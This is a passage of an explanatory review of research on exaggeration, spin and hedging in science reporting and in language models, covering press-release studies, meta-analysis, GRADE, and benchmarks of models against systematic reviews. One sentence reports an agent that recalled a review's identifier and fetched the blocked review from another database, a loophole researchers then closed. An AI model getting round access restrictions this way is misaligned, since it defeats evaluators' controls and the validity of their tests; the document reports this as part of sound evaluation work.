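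| Type of exaggeration | Press releases that had it | News stories, if the press release had it | News stories, if it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Stronger causal claim from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal or cell study applied to humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |

The study was observational, so it can't prove that press releases caused the exaggerations in the news. Some findings may be easy for anyone writing about them to exaggerate. But journalists often work directly from press releases, so a causal link is likely. The exaggeration also brought the universities little extra coverage. Journalists covered 57% of the press releases with inflated causal claims and 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

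Sumner and colleagues measured exaggeration against the journal article. They point out that many articles already exaggerate, so their rates are probably underestimates. A follow-up, *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, found inflated causal claims in 28% of press releases in 2014 and 13% in 2015, after the first study had received wide publicity. The confidence intervals overlap and other things may have changed, but the drop suggests that press officers can do better.

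### Spin sways clinicians, and models more

Boutron, Altman and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, tested whether spin affects expert readers. They took spun abstracts of cancer trials that had found no statistically significant effect on their main outcome, and rewrote each one without the spin. They then randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read one abstract, half of them with spin. On a scale from 0 to 10, the clinicians who read a spun abstract rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). They also rated the trial 0.59 points less rigorous, so they seem to have noticed a problem even though they thought better of the treatment.

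Patients and caregivers may be easier to sway. Boutron's *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news* reports that spin in news stories raised their ratings of a treatment's benefit by 1.7 to 2.3 points.

Yun and colleagues gave 22 language models 30 pairs of abstracts from the clinicians' experiment and asked them the same questions. The models rated the treatment 3.38 points more beneficial, on average, when the abstract had spin. All 22 models had a larger gap than the clinicians' 0.71.

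This does not mean that spin misleads the models five times as much as it misleads clinicians. Some of the gap between ratings of the two versions is justified, because the people who removed the spin also added results missing from the original abstracts. In the breast cancer example, they added that 35.4% of the women on A had died, compared with 33.5% on B. The clinicians read the same pairs, so this applies equally to them, but a model may also use more of the ten-point scale than a cautious doctor does. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and several were small, with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Still, the gap was in the same direction for all 22 models, which is hard to dismiss.

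The spin also carried over into the models' summaries. Yun and colleagues had the models summarise each abstract for a ten-year-old, then separately asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o Mini and OpenBioLLM 70B the benefit question using only those summaries. The gaps were 2.47, 3.59 and 4.32 points. They depended much more on which model rated the summary than on which model wrote it. Since the raters are susceptible to spin, we can't tell from these figures how far a human reader would be misled, or whether the summaries made the spin worse.

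### Models can detect spin and still be misled

When Yun and colleagues asked the models directly whether an abstract contained spin, the models were right 67% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time. But even the models that scored above 80% mostly failed to allow for spin when asked about the treatment, and their benefit gaps were larger than the clinicians'.

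One remedy is to make the model use what it can detect. The table shows how much the benefit gap shrank when the researchers tried this. The second set of abstracts came from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, and GPT-4o wrote the versions without spin.

| Information or instruction given | Gap, 30 cancer pairs | Gap, 150 other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit question only | 3.38 | 1.99 |
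| The model's own earlier verdict on spin | 2.59 | 2.00 |
| The correct verdict on spin | 1.94 | 1.05 |
| Instruction to look for spin, then answer | 1.14 | Smaller than 1.99, larger than 1.05 |

Asking the models to look for spin first worked very well on the cancer abstracts and less well on the second set. That may be partly because the models were worse at detecting spin in the second set, averaging 60% accuracy.

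A smaller gap between ratings with and without spin isn't always an improvement. A model that answered 0 to everything would have no gap. For an abstract about a method for detecting precancerous changes in the cervix, GPT-4o Mini originally rated the method 7 with spin and 3 without. After the instruction to look for spin, it gave 4 and 2, so its rating of the honest version fell too. Every trial in the cancer set had missed its main outcome, so the experiment can't show whether the instruction would also lower ratings of treatments that work. Testing that would require giving the same instruction with accurate abstracts of successful trials.

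Some evidence suggests that instructions can make a model too suspicious. Ajdovec and colleagues studied outcome switching, where researchers report a different outcome from the one they set out to measure. They asked small language models whether pairs of outcomes matched. "Log HbA1c" and "glycaemic control" match because both refer to blood sugar, but "pain severity and knee range of motion" and "pain" do not. The models were accepting too many partial matches, so the team told them to require every component to match. Llama 3 8B then recognised only 33% of the true matches, down from 58%, so it would have wrongly flagged most researchers who had not switched outcomes.

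The best combination of three models reached an F1 score of 0.78, where 1 means finding every true match and no false ones. Older, smaller models trained specifically for this task had scored 0.87 to 0.90, but on an easier version of the data that included duplicates.

False alarms can also inflate estimates of how common spin is. In *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models*, a model flagged possible or probable spin in 44.6% of 663 abstracts. On 60 abstracts with known answers, it had caught all the spin but wrongly flagged about 9% of the clean ones. If those error rates held for the larger set, the true figure would be about 39%.

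### RIGOURATE: checking claims against the rest of the paper

Most automatic fact-checking sorts claims into true and false. In *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language*, Wright (2022) argues that this misses the subtle changes common in science reporting. An overstated claim is usually partly true, so it is more useful to ask how far it exceeds the evidence.

In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built a system to answer this from the paper alone. They took 872 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, two machine-learning conferences with public peer reviews. To avoid disputed cases, they kept only papers whose reviewers had all given the same overall score. Eight language models then labelled the data in three steps.

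1. The models read each sentence of the abstract and introduction and voted on whether it was one of the researchers' own claims or just background. This produced 10,641 claims.
2. For each claim, they picked out the relevant evidence from the body of the paper. All eight read the text, and the five that could process images also examined the figures.
3. They scored each claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated), first from the paper alone and then again with each peer review added.

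The reviews made the models harsher, raising scores by only 0.028 on average, but the models agreed with one another more closely, perhaps because reviewers had pointed out weaknesses that were hard to spot from the paper alone. To check the scores, two evaluators with PhD-level expertise rated 30 claims each. Krippendorff's alpha between the human and model ratings was 0.62, which is respectable for such a subjective judgement but is based on very few claims.

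James and colleagues then trained smaller models to reproduce the scores. They measured success with the concordance correlation coefficient:

concordance = 2*r**s*₁*s*₂ / [*s*₁² + *s*₂² + (*m*₁ − *m*₂)²]

Here *r* is the ordinary correlation between the model's scores and the labels, *s*₁ and *s*₂ are their standard deviations, and *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their means. A model that scored every claim 0.2 too high would have a correlation of 1 but a concordance below 1. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, concordance rose from 0.323 before training to 0.529 after training on text, and to 0.578 when the training included figures. Models without this training, some of them much larger, reached at most 0.493.

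These numbers measure agreement with labels from other models, averaged over the panel. Training brought Qwen3-VL-8B's judgments closer to the panel's, but the panel's may be wrong. Leaving out any one of the eight models hardly changed the scores, so no single model dominated, but that test would not detect an error that all eight shared. One such error could be the leniency towards research conclusions that Peters and colleagues found in chatbots.

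Finding the evidence is also far from solved. After training, the best retrieval model's top 20 passages contained 48% of the evidence the panel had marked as relevant. The scoring tests used evidence the panel had selected, so a complete system that had to find the evidence itself might do worse. It could label a claim overstated because it had missed the paragraph that supports it.

### One body of evidence at four strengths

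James and colleagues showed how wording affects the scores by scoring four claims about the same evidence. The evidence came from a paper about sentence embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent sentences. The paper's experiments showed that embeddings tend to move towards the origin, where all the numbers are zero, during one kind of training.

| Claim | Score |
|---|---|
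| "We formally prove" that training makes embeddings converge at the origin | 0.85 |
| Analyses "indicate a consistent inward movement", which "clarifies under-represented regions" | 0.6 |
| "We find" that the space is directed towards the origin, with more areas better defined | 0.2 |
| Observations "suggest" that the movement is "one of several dynamics" that organise the space | 0.1 |

The highest score is clearly right, since the paper contained measurements and plots but no proof. The model also gave sensible reasons for the 0.6: the word "consistent" was a problem, and the evidence did not address under-represented regions at all. The claims therefore differ in content as well as strength, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of a hedge.

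The two low scores are less clear. "We find" is a fair way to report something the researchers measured, and is arguably closer than "suggest" to what the evidence supports. The model rated the more tentative claim higher, partly because the other did not mention the conditions in which the movement occurred.

A more general problem is that RIGOURATE's scale can capture optimistic extrapolation but not understatement. "Something may happen to the embeddings during training" would presumably score near 0, although it leaves out most of the result.

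### The risk of reading only the abstract

Many papers are behind paywalls, so a model may have learned about a finding only from its abstract and be unable to check the claim against the body. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), Thelwall had an OpenAI model, GPT-OSS 120B, rate how strongly researchers stated their main result in different sections of the same article. The articles came from eight journals from one publisher, with 193 to 2,955 usable articles per journal. The discussion section had the weakest claims in six of the journals. In the other two, the humanities and social science journals, claims were similarly strong across sections.

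This conflicts with Grawitch's view that discussion sections make stronger claims than abstracts. Grawitch was writing about elite medical journals, which Thelwall did not study. But Boutron and colleagues' 2010 sample also had more spin in abstracts, with 58% of abstract conclusions containing it compared with 43% of discussion sections. A discussion may sound weaker because it includes speculation about causes, so it isn't necessarily the better guide. Thelwall gave the model the whole article each time and did not test what it would tell a user after seeing only the abstract.

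Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, asking OpenAI's o1 whether each of 250 cancer trials had met its main goal. It was right for 92% when it saw only the abstract's conclusions, and for 97% when it saw the title and full abstract. From the conclusions alone, o1 judged ten trials successful that had missed their goal. Six of those ten conclusions did not mention the main outcome. Two others contained no spin, and o1 had mistaken the comparison treatment for the one being tested.

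The trials came from seven leading journals, and 104 of them had missed their goal, so conclusions alone misled o1 about roughly one failed trial in ten. That rate is fairly low given how common spin is, although a yes-or-no question won't show when conclusions merely exaggerate a benefit. An editor could also use the method as a quick warning system, asking a model the same question with the full abstract and with only its conclusions, then looking more closely when the answers differ. This can't help when the researchers left the disappointing result out of the abstract.

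### Whether papers have become less hedged since ChatGPT

Scientists now use language models to draft and edit papers. Because these models often strip out hedges when paraphrasing, the papers themselves may become more assertive. Jang, Lee and Choi (2026), in *SciZoom*, counted hedges in 44,946 machine-learning papers from 2020 to 2025. In abstracts, the frequency of words such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" fell 22.8% after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. At the average length of 177 words, that is a drop from about one hedge in every three abstracts to one in every four. The frequency of assertive words such as "prove" and "demonstrate" hardly changed.

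Jang and colleagues think this pattern is consistent with language models removing expressions of doubt, and they limit the claim to machine learning. But comparing averages before and after a date can't distinguish a new cause from an existing trend. Hedging in the journal *Science* declined between 1997 and 2021, according to earlier work that Thelwall cites.

Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, dealt with this by modelling the earlier trend. They used the abstracts of 638,937 preprints, papers that researchers post online before peer review, and fitted this equation to the monthly averages:

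*y* = β₀ + β₁*t* + β₂*I* + β₃*T* + error

Here *t* counts months from the start, *I* switches from 0 to 1 in November 2022, and *T* counts the months after that. β₁ is the trend before that month, β₂ is any sudden jump, and β₃ is the change in the trend. For hedges, β₃ was negative for artificial intelligence, statistics and quantitative biology on the preprint site arXiv, and positive on medRxiv, which hosts medical preprints. A negative β₃ means that hedging began to fall faster or rise more slowly than before, so it does not by itself show that hedges became rarer.

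On medRxiv, the trend in words expressing certainty also turned upwards, so medical researchers did not simply become more cautious. Differences in how researchers use language models could explain the contrast between fields, but so could changes in topics, editing or translation. Hubarava and Ineichen do not attribute the shifts to language models. Both teams counted words from fixed lists, so they couldn't distinguish hedges that the evidence required from habitual ones. To find out whether papers now overclaim more, researchers would need to compare claims with results in papers from before and after 2022.

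## When studies disagree

Papers can seem to contradict one another even when each reports its own result fairly. A model that faithfully repeats every result may then leave the reader believing that the question is completely unsettled. The defensible core of the evidence is the strongest statement the studies support together, and finding it usually takes some arithmetic.

### Two trials that only seem to conflict

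Suppose two trials test whether a course improves sleep, using the same rating scale. The first finds an improvement of 0.30 points, with a standard error of 0.10. The standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true value by chance. The second, smaller trial finds an improvement of 0.00, with a standard error of 0.20. The 95% confidence intervals, which extend 1.96 standard errors either side of each estimate, are 0.10 to 0.50 and −0.39 to 0.39. Only the first result is statistically significant, and a model might report that one trial found a benefit and the other did not.

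That misreports the evidence, because the second trial's interval contains 0.30. Its result is compatible with no benefit, but also with the benefit the first trial found. To check whether the trials conflict, divide the difference between the estimates by the standard error of that difference:

*z* = (0.30 − 0.00) / √(0.10² + 0.20²) = 0.30 / 0.22 ≈ 1.3

If both trials were measuring the same true effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 18% of the time. Cochrane, an international organisation that produces systematic reviews, which assess all the relevant studies on a question, requires reviewers to use a formal test when they compare subgroups of patients. It warns that going by which subgroup reached statistical significance can be "very misleading".

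Since chance could easily explain the gap, a reviewer can pool the two results. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, describe the most common method, a weighted average in which each study's weight is 1 divided by its squared standard error. The weights here are 100 and 25:

pooled effect = (100 × 0.30 + 25 × 0.00) / (100 + 25) = 0.24

standard error = 1 / √(100 + 25) ≈ 0.09

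The pooled interval runs from 0.06 to 0.42. The second trial lowered the estimate a little and made it slightly more precise, but it did not come close to cancelling the first trial's result. A fair summary is that the two trials together show an improvement of about a quarter of a point, though the true figure could be much smaller or larger.

### What pooling assumes

The calculation above is a fixed-effect analysis, which assumes that both trials estimate the same underlying effect. If the courses or the patients differed, the true effects might differ too. A random-effects analysis allows for this by estimating how much the effects vary between studies and adding that variance, τ², to each study's own:

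weight = 1 / (SE² + τ²)

The simplest version of this method gives a τ² of 0.02 for the two sleep trials. The pooled effect becomes 0.20 with a standard error of 0.14, and the interval, from −0.08 to 0.48, now includes zero. The small trial's share of the weight rises from 20% to 33%, which fits Cochrane's warning in its training slides (2022) that random-effects analyses favour small studies.

So the result is less secure than the fixed-effect figure suggests. Two trials provide almost no information about how much an effect varies, so a reviewer can't tell from the data alone which analysis is right and has to judge how similar the trials were. If they were nearly identical, 0.24 is a good estimate. Otherwise, 0.24 still describes the average effect in these two trials, but it may not predict the effect in a third trial well. In both cases, "one found it, one did not" is a bad summary.

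Pooling also doesn't remove bias. If a flaw in the first trial had inflated its estimate by 0.15, the pooled estimate would be 0.12 too high, with the same standard error. Flawed studies can bias the result in either direction, and Cochrane's older handbook warns of false negative conclusions as well as false positive ones. Missing studies can also bias the result when researchers publish their successes but not their failures. If one trial had produced several papers, a model could easily count it more than once, which would make the result look more precise than it is.

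A pooled average can hide real disagreement between studies. *Core GRADE 3* (Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two invented sets of four trials. In the first set, every trial finds that treatment cuts the risk of a bad outcome by 24% to 29%. In the second, two trials find cuts of more than half and the other two find increases of 17% and 25%, and the confidence intervals of the two pairs don't overlap. The pooled reductions are nearly identical, at 27% and 26%, so a report that gave only the averages would leave out the disagreement in the second set.

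### GRADE and the words that go with it

Medicine has a standard way of turning such judgements into a level of certainty. GRADE stands for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation, and more than 100 organisations endorse it, according to BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?*. Reviewers rate the evidence separately for each outcome. Randomised trials start at high certainty and observational studies at low. Reviewers can then take off one or two levels for each of five reasons:

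- *Risk of bias*: the studies' design or conduct may have distorted their results.
- *Imprecision*: the confidence interval is wide enough to include effects that would lead to different decisions.
- *Inconsistency*: results vary between studies and nobody can explain why.
- *Indirectness*: the patients, treatments or outcomes differ from those in the question. The dulaglutide trial would lose certainty here if the question were about preventing kidney damage, because it measured blood sugar.
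- *Publication bias*: unfavourable studies are probably missing.

Reviewers can also raise the rating, for instance when an effect is very large. Hill's nickel refiners would be a natural candidate.

*Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) matches each level of certainty to specific wording, which makes GRADE unusually useful for judging how strongly a model should state a claim.

| Certainty | What it means | Wording for a benefit |
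|---|---|---|
| High | The true effect is very likely close to the estimate | "improves" |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close to the estimate | "likely improves" |
| Low | The true effect might be markedly different | "may improve" |
| Very low | The true effect is probably markedly different | "very uncertain" whether it improves |

On this scale, changing "may improve" to "improves" raises a claim from low certainty to high. The reverse change is an equally large error, although it looks cautious.

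The right word also depends on the question. In one review of patients with pneumonia, corticosteroids prevented an estimated 29 deaths per 1,000, with an interval from 6 to 52. Reviewers who ask only whether the drugs reduce deaths need not lower their certainty for imprecision. Reviewers who ask whether the benefit is important must first choose the smallest benefit that would matter. If they choose 5 deaths per 1,000, the whole interval is above it. If they choose 10, part of the interval is below it, and "has an important benefit" becomes "likely has an important benefit". Two careful panels could therefore describe the same data differently. BMJ Best Practice calls GRADE subjective and claims only that it makes the judgements transparent.

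### When expected biology overrides the evidence

All of this assumes the reviewer knows which results are comparable. One paper may report that a drug raises the level of a protein and another that it lowers it, and both may be right if the doses or tissues differed. In *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation*, Zeevi, Jensen and Strome (2026) tested whether models can work out which findings belong together and then reach a surprising answer from them.

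Their puzzle involves 12 laboratories. A copying error may have flipped all of a laboratory's records, so that every increase reads as a decrease and vice versa. Some pairs of laboratories ran the same experiment, and the true result was the same in both. If their records agree, either both sets are flipped or neither is. If they disagree, exactly one is flipped. Writing *x* = 0 for intact records and *x* = 1 for flipped ones, each shared experiment gives a constraint such as

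*x*_A ⊕ *x*_B = 0 (same) or *x*_A ⊕ *x*_C = 1 (different)

where ⊕ is "exclusive or", which equals 1 only when the two values differ. The constraints can't all hold. If A matches B and B matches C, for example, A can't differ from C. The task is to find the assignment that satisfies as many as possible. Each puzzle had 22 such constraints plus two laboratories whose status the model was told. Exactly one assignment satisfied 23 of the 24 constraints, one runner-up satisfied 22, and no other satisfied more than 21.

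The models saw each of 48 puzzles in five forms. One listed the constraints directly. The other four presented them as 44 short laboratory reports, two for each experiment, worded differently and with nothing to show which reports belonged together. In the "biology-favoured" version, the runner-up fitted textbook expectations much better than the best-supported answer did. For the "neutral" version, Zeevi and colleagues reversed both reports of selected experiments. This removed the biological preference but left the constraints unchanged, because two laboratories that had disagreed still disagreed. The last two forms used the biology-favoured reports and asked the model to put the problem into formal terms first. One of them added a sentence stating that two laboratories had independently performed each experiment.

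The table gives the number of puzzles, out of 48, in which each model found the best-supported answer.

| Model | Bare constraints | Biology-favoured | Neutral | Favoured, asked to formalise | Favoured, formalise and told of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43 | 31 | 37 | 42 | 41 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 35 | 13 | 29 | 24 | 29 |
| GPT-5.5 | 35 | 6 | 15 | 15 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46 | 13 | 38 | 21 | 44 |
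| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48 | 15 | 38 | 27 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 44 | 0 | 33 | 4 | 30 |

When the puzzles were given as bare constraints, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 90% of the time and Claude Opus 5 was right 96% of the time. In biology-favoured prose, their accuracy fell to 65% and 27%. Claude's errors followed a pattern, with the model choosing the runner-up in 34 of the 48 puzzles, but in only one when the biological preference was removed.

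Zeevi and colleagues saw only the final answers, so they can't tell how the models reached them. Either removing the pull of biological plausibility or explaining the pairing restored most of Claude Opus 5's performance. These two results are consistent with a model relying on plausibility when it fails to work out how the evidence fits together, but they don't establish that mechanism. GPT-5.6 Sol's performance recovered with only the general request to formalise.

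GPT-5.6 Sol's 12.5-point gain in the neutral version was not statistically significant, but its interval runs from −4 to 29 points, so the model may still be sensitive to expected biology. Claude's gain was significant, at 52 points. The difference between the two gains is also significant, with a *z* of about 3.2 by a rough version of the earlier calculation. This direct comparison is needed because, as in the sleep trials, a significant result alongside a non-significant one does not establish a difference.

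Preferring the expected biology can be reasonable. A scientist who reads that a well-known reaction ran backwards should suspect the record, and Zeevi and colleagues don't claim that following the constraints is always better science. But the prompts allowed for one inconsistent result, and the runner-up leaves two constraints unsatisfied. The "expected" directions also came from a model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which helped to write the experiments and might have found them easier to pair up. Both main models came closer to consistency when weighing just two opposing results of equal strength. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports that their odds differed from the sum of the separate updates by factors of roughly 1.06 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.4 for Claude Opus 5.

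### Models against systematic reviews

Real studies are messier, and systematic reviews provide an expert answer to compare with. For *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) took 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews and gave 24 models the studies behind each conclusion, as full texts where possible and otherwise as abstracts. The models had to classify each outcome as higher, lower or no different with the treatment, the effect as uncertain, or the data as insufficient. The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the review 62% of the time.

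Models did best when the answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect", which they rarely chose. One review compared daily COVID-19 testing in schools to ten days of isolation. It rated the effect on infections as uncertain because many test results were missing and the confidence interval was wide. None of the 24 models answered this question correctly. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference", relying on a result for infections with symptoms when the question was about all infections.

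The opposite error also occurred. Another review pooled two studies on whether a surgical drain affects the formation of lymphocysts (pockets of fluid) and found no significant difference. DeepSeek V3 answered "uncertain effect", calling the evidence conflicting because one study pointed to a lower rate and the other showed no significant difference. It had compared the two studies' conclusions without combining their numbers.

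It is less clear whether DeepSeek's answer was wrong. The annotators recorded "no significant difference" as "no difference", so an inconclusive result can appear in the answer key as a negative one. "Uncertain" would be the better supported answer unless the pooled interval was narrow. The key also treats "may reduce" and "reduces" as the same answer, so a model can score full marks even if it drops every hedge.

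DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study, read alone, pointed to the review's answer, and 41% when none did. Polzak and colleagues take this as a sign that models can't look critically at their sources. But part of the gap comes from the method, because DeepSeek V3 itself had judged what each study pointed to. Asking models to grade each study's design first didn't solve the problem, and DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by nearly 20 points.

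In newer tests, models write conclusions. For *MedMeta*, Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) gave models the abstracts behind 81 meta-analyses, and a panel of model judges compared the models' conclusions with the published ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, at 3.17 out of 5. It scored 2.90 without the abstracts, using only the title and what it had learned in training, so a good score is weak evidence that a model has synthesised the abstracts.

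Ha and colleagues then reversed the factual claims in every abstract. Scores dropped to about 1 because the models wrote coherent conclusions from the false evidence. Ha and colleagues count this as a failure to reject misinformation, whereas in the laboratory puzzles the mistake was letting prior knowledge override the record. A model could avoid both mistakes by reporting what the supplied studies imply and separately noting that this conflicts with its prior knowledge.

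In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) made agents find the evidence themselves for more than 9,000 questions from Cochrane reviews. They blocked access to the reviews, and closed a loophole after DeepSeek-V4-Pro recalled a review's identifier and used it to fetch the review from another database. The score combines the share of an agent's facts that the review supports with the share of the review's main facts that the agent covers. The best of these agents, o3-deep-research, scored 0.337 out of 1. Consumer tools such as Google AI Overview, which could look up the reviews, scored 0.361 to 0.522. A true statement counts against an agent if the review doesn't mention it, so these scores are not accuracy rates. They also don't measure whether the agents overstated or understated the evidence.

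### Open questions and settled ones

Together, the streptokinase trials showed that the drug saves lives. They differed mainly in whether their results were statistically significant, so writing "studies disagree about whether it saves lives" would have made a settled question look open. A user who asks for "both sides" can push a model towards the same false balance.

Experts sometimes disagree for good reasons. Study results may differ by more than chance would explain, with no convincing reason why. Reviewers may accept the same estimate but differ over how far to trust the studies or how large a benefit must be to matter. A model should say which of these reasons applies, since "experts disagree" could mean any of them. The benchmarks above can't test this well, because they take the answer to each question from a single review. Polzak and colleagues suggest adding a consensus of several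 experts. Recording where those experts disagree would be at least as useful.

The same studies can settle one question and leave another open. Guyatt and colleagues' *Core GRADE 3* includes 13 trials of injecting local anaesthetic around the knee after a knee replacement. Twelve found less pain with the injections, so there is little dispute that they help. But if a reduction must be at least 10 points on a 100-point scale to matter to patients, eight trials reached that threshold and five fell short. An accurate answer is that the injections reduce pain, but it is less certain whether they reduce it enough to matter.

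## Hedging that hides a clear result

A model can also judge the evidence correctly but state its conclusion vaguely. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) found this when asking models whether anyone had already studied a particular research question, which researchers often ask before starting a project. A vague answer could lead a researcher to drop a good idea, or a peer reviewer to undervalue the first paper to answer that research question.

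### Clear when forced to choose, vague otherwise

To get open questions, Zyskind took 40 from the highest-rated papers at the 2026 Conference on Language Modeling. Reviewers had accepted these papers as new, and the papers appeared after the models were trained. The models could search for papers from before the submission deadline, but not for the one that answered a given question.

Each model answered every question twice, in separate sessions. In the ordinary version, a researcher about to start a project asks whether the question has "already been studied". In the forced version, the model must answer YES or NO and give a probability that someone has studied the question. The model receives the papers it found for its ordinary answer, so both answers rest on the same evidence.

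Two other models then labelled each ordinary answer as "studied", "open" or "hedged". To count as open, an answer had to state that nobody had studied the question and describe earlier work in a way that fitted. Hedged answers included those that called the question partly studied, and those that called it open but described related work as having done most of it. The reporting gap is the difference between how often a model judges a question to be open when asked directly and how often its ordinary answer says so:

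gap = 100 × [Pr(forced answer is NO) − Pr(ordinary answer is open)]

| Model | Judged unstudied when forced (%) | Plainly open in ordinary answer (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98 | 8 | 90 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100 | 38 | 62 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92 | 35 | 57 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98 | 68 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78 | 48 | 30 |

Of the 40 questions, Astra judged 39 to be unstudied but said so plainly for only three. The sample is small, but the 95% confidence interval for Astra's gap runs from 80 to 98 points, so chance can't explain it.

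One question was whether a language model can predict which personal information someone will share from a few of their past decisions. GPT-6 Sol's ordinary answer began "Yes—substantially, though your exact setting may still be open." When forced to choose, it answered NO and gave a 30% probability that an earlier study existed.

A model that puts the chance that an earlier study exists at 30% has some reason to hedge, and a forced NO doesn't show that doubt. So part of the gap may reflect real uncertainty, but uncertainty can't explain most of it. Zyskind found that in 127 of the 210 cases where a model had put the probability at 10% or less, its ordinary answer still implied that earlier work had answered some or all of the question.

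The models had no such trouble with questions that someone had already answered, as long as they were given the answering paper. When Zyskind supplied it, the models plainly reported the earlier study in 88% to 100% of ordinary answers, which rules out a general reluctance to commit. But when Zyskind withheld the papers for 40 studied questions, Astra called 42% of the questions plainly open. A researcher who believed Astra could spend months repeating published work.

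### One answer can make both errors

In its answer about privacy, GPT-6 Sol cited a paper on simulating people's privacy decisions and warned that the broad idea would be "difficult to present as new". That paper had tested other privacy settings and used much more of each person's history. The answer assumed that the paper's results extended beyond what it had tested, and so understated how much remains to be discovered.

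Zyskind measured the first of these errors with questions built from published papers. Starting from a question that a paper answers, Zyskind changed one core part, such as the method or the outcome, or changed two, or moved the question to a distant field. A grader, GPT-6 Astra, then scored how much of the new question each cited paper covered:

- 4: the paper answers the question.
- 3: it differs in one core part.
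- 2: it differs in several.
- 1 or 0: it shares only the topic, or nothing.

A claim counted as wrong if the model described a paper as a 3 or 4 and the grader gave it 2 or less. Astra, Luna and Sonnet made 138 wrong claims about questions with two changed parts or a distant field. Zyskind then had the models check the cited papers separately, usually with the full text, and they rejected 120 of the 138. They also kept 230 of 245 correct claims about questions with one changed part, so they were not rejecting everything.

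The problem also appears with the 40 real questions. Of the 43 near-match claims, 34 were wrong, and the models rejected 31 of those 34 when checking them. Astra was grading some of its own answers, but with those excluded, the other systems still rejected 25 of 28. Likewise, models could recognise spin when asked about it directly but failed to use that ability when asked about something else.

### What sets off the hedging

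Closely related work seems to be a major trigger for hedging. Zyskind gave the models each open question along with four papers, including the one the question was built from. Replacing that paper with one that shared only the topic cut hedged answers from 61% to 33%. The forced judgements barely changed, with 97% of the questions judged open before the swap and 91% after.

The average hides a large difference between developers. Hedging fell by about 50 points in each OpenAI model, by 12 in Sonnet and by 5 in Fable, but rose by 2 in Opus. The Claude models remembered most of the missing papers from training, which may be why removing them made less difference. Across all six systems, the swap cut hedging by 47 points when the model did not remember the paper and by 14 when it did.

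The effect was also much smaller for the 40 real questions, where removing the closest paper reduced hedging by 12 points more than removing a less related one. The smaller effect is unsurprising because nobody had made those questions by altering a particular paper.

It is useful to tell a researcher about a closely related paper, but it is a mistake to describe the paper as though it already included the step the researcher is proposing.

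Across 22 models given identical papers, more capable models had larger gaps, with a correlation of 0.81 between the gap and a public index of capability. Part of this correlation comes from how the gap is calculated, because a weak model that wrongly judges open questions to be studied gives fewer NO answers, which makes its gap small or negative. But the formula can't explain why more capable models also reported open status less often on the 40 real questions, with a correlation of −0.75.

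The trend is less certain among current models. Without the six older ones, the correlation falls to 0.59, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.89. Seven of the 22 models are versions of Qwen, so those seven are hardly independent cases. Nobody has established why capable models hedge more. They have memorized more of the source papers, but adjusting for this left the correlation almost unchanged.

### Building the answer from the model's own judgement

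To fix this, Zyskind assembles the answer from parts the model gets right. A fixed template gives the model's forced judgement, then uses the model's separate check of the closest paper to explain what that paper leaves unanswered, and then lists the other papers as related work. No model writes the final text, so none can blur the conclusion again. The share of Astra's answers that plainly reported that the question was open rose from 8% to 95%. When all six systems worked from the same lists of papers, the average share rose from 52% to 92%.

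This improvement is largely built in, because the template copies out the forced judgement, including its mistakes. With the shared lists, Fable wrongly judged 18% of the open questions to be studied, and Opus 15%, though neither had plainly called any of them studied in its ordinary answers. The template makes vague answers clear, which is worse than leaving them vague when the judgement is wrong.

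Simpler changes had mixed results. Telling models to state their judgement first raised plain reporting only from 52% to 63%, because their descriptions of earlier work then undercut that judgement. Rewording the request helped far more. On 30 constructed open questions, Astra's rate rose from 3% to 80% when the user asked which published studies had addressed the question and what they had found, compared with 83% for the template. Asking "Is this research question novel?" had the opposite effect, with a gap of 98 points for Astra. Users may therefore get a much clearer answer by asking about studies instead of novelty.

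The readers in Zyskind's experiment were also models, so it is unknown whether any of this changes what researchers do. These readers recommended pursuing the project while explaining what it adds after 84% of the answers that were not plainly open and 23% of those that were. But most researchers have to explain what their work adds anyway, and a reader recommended dropping the project after only one of 240 answers. The template also affected these readers inconsistently. The share recommending an explanation barely changed for one pair of reader models (52% to 49%) but fell from 70% to 39% for another pair.

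### Why people accept "suggests" and dislike "might"

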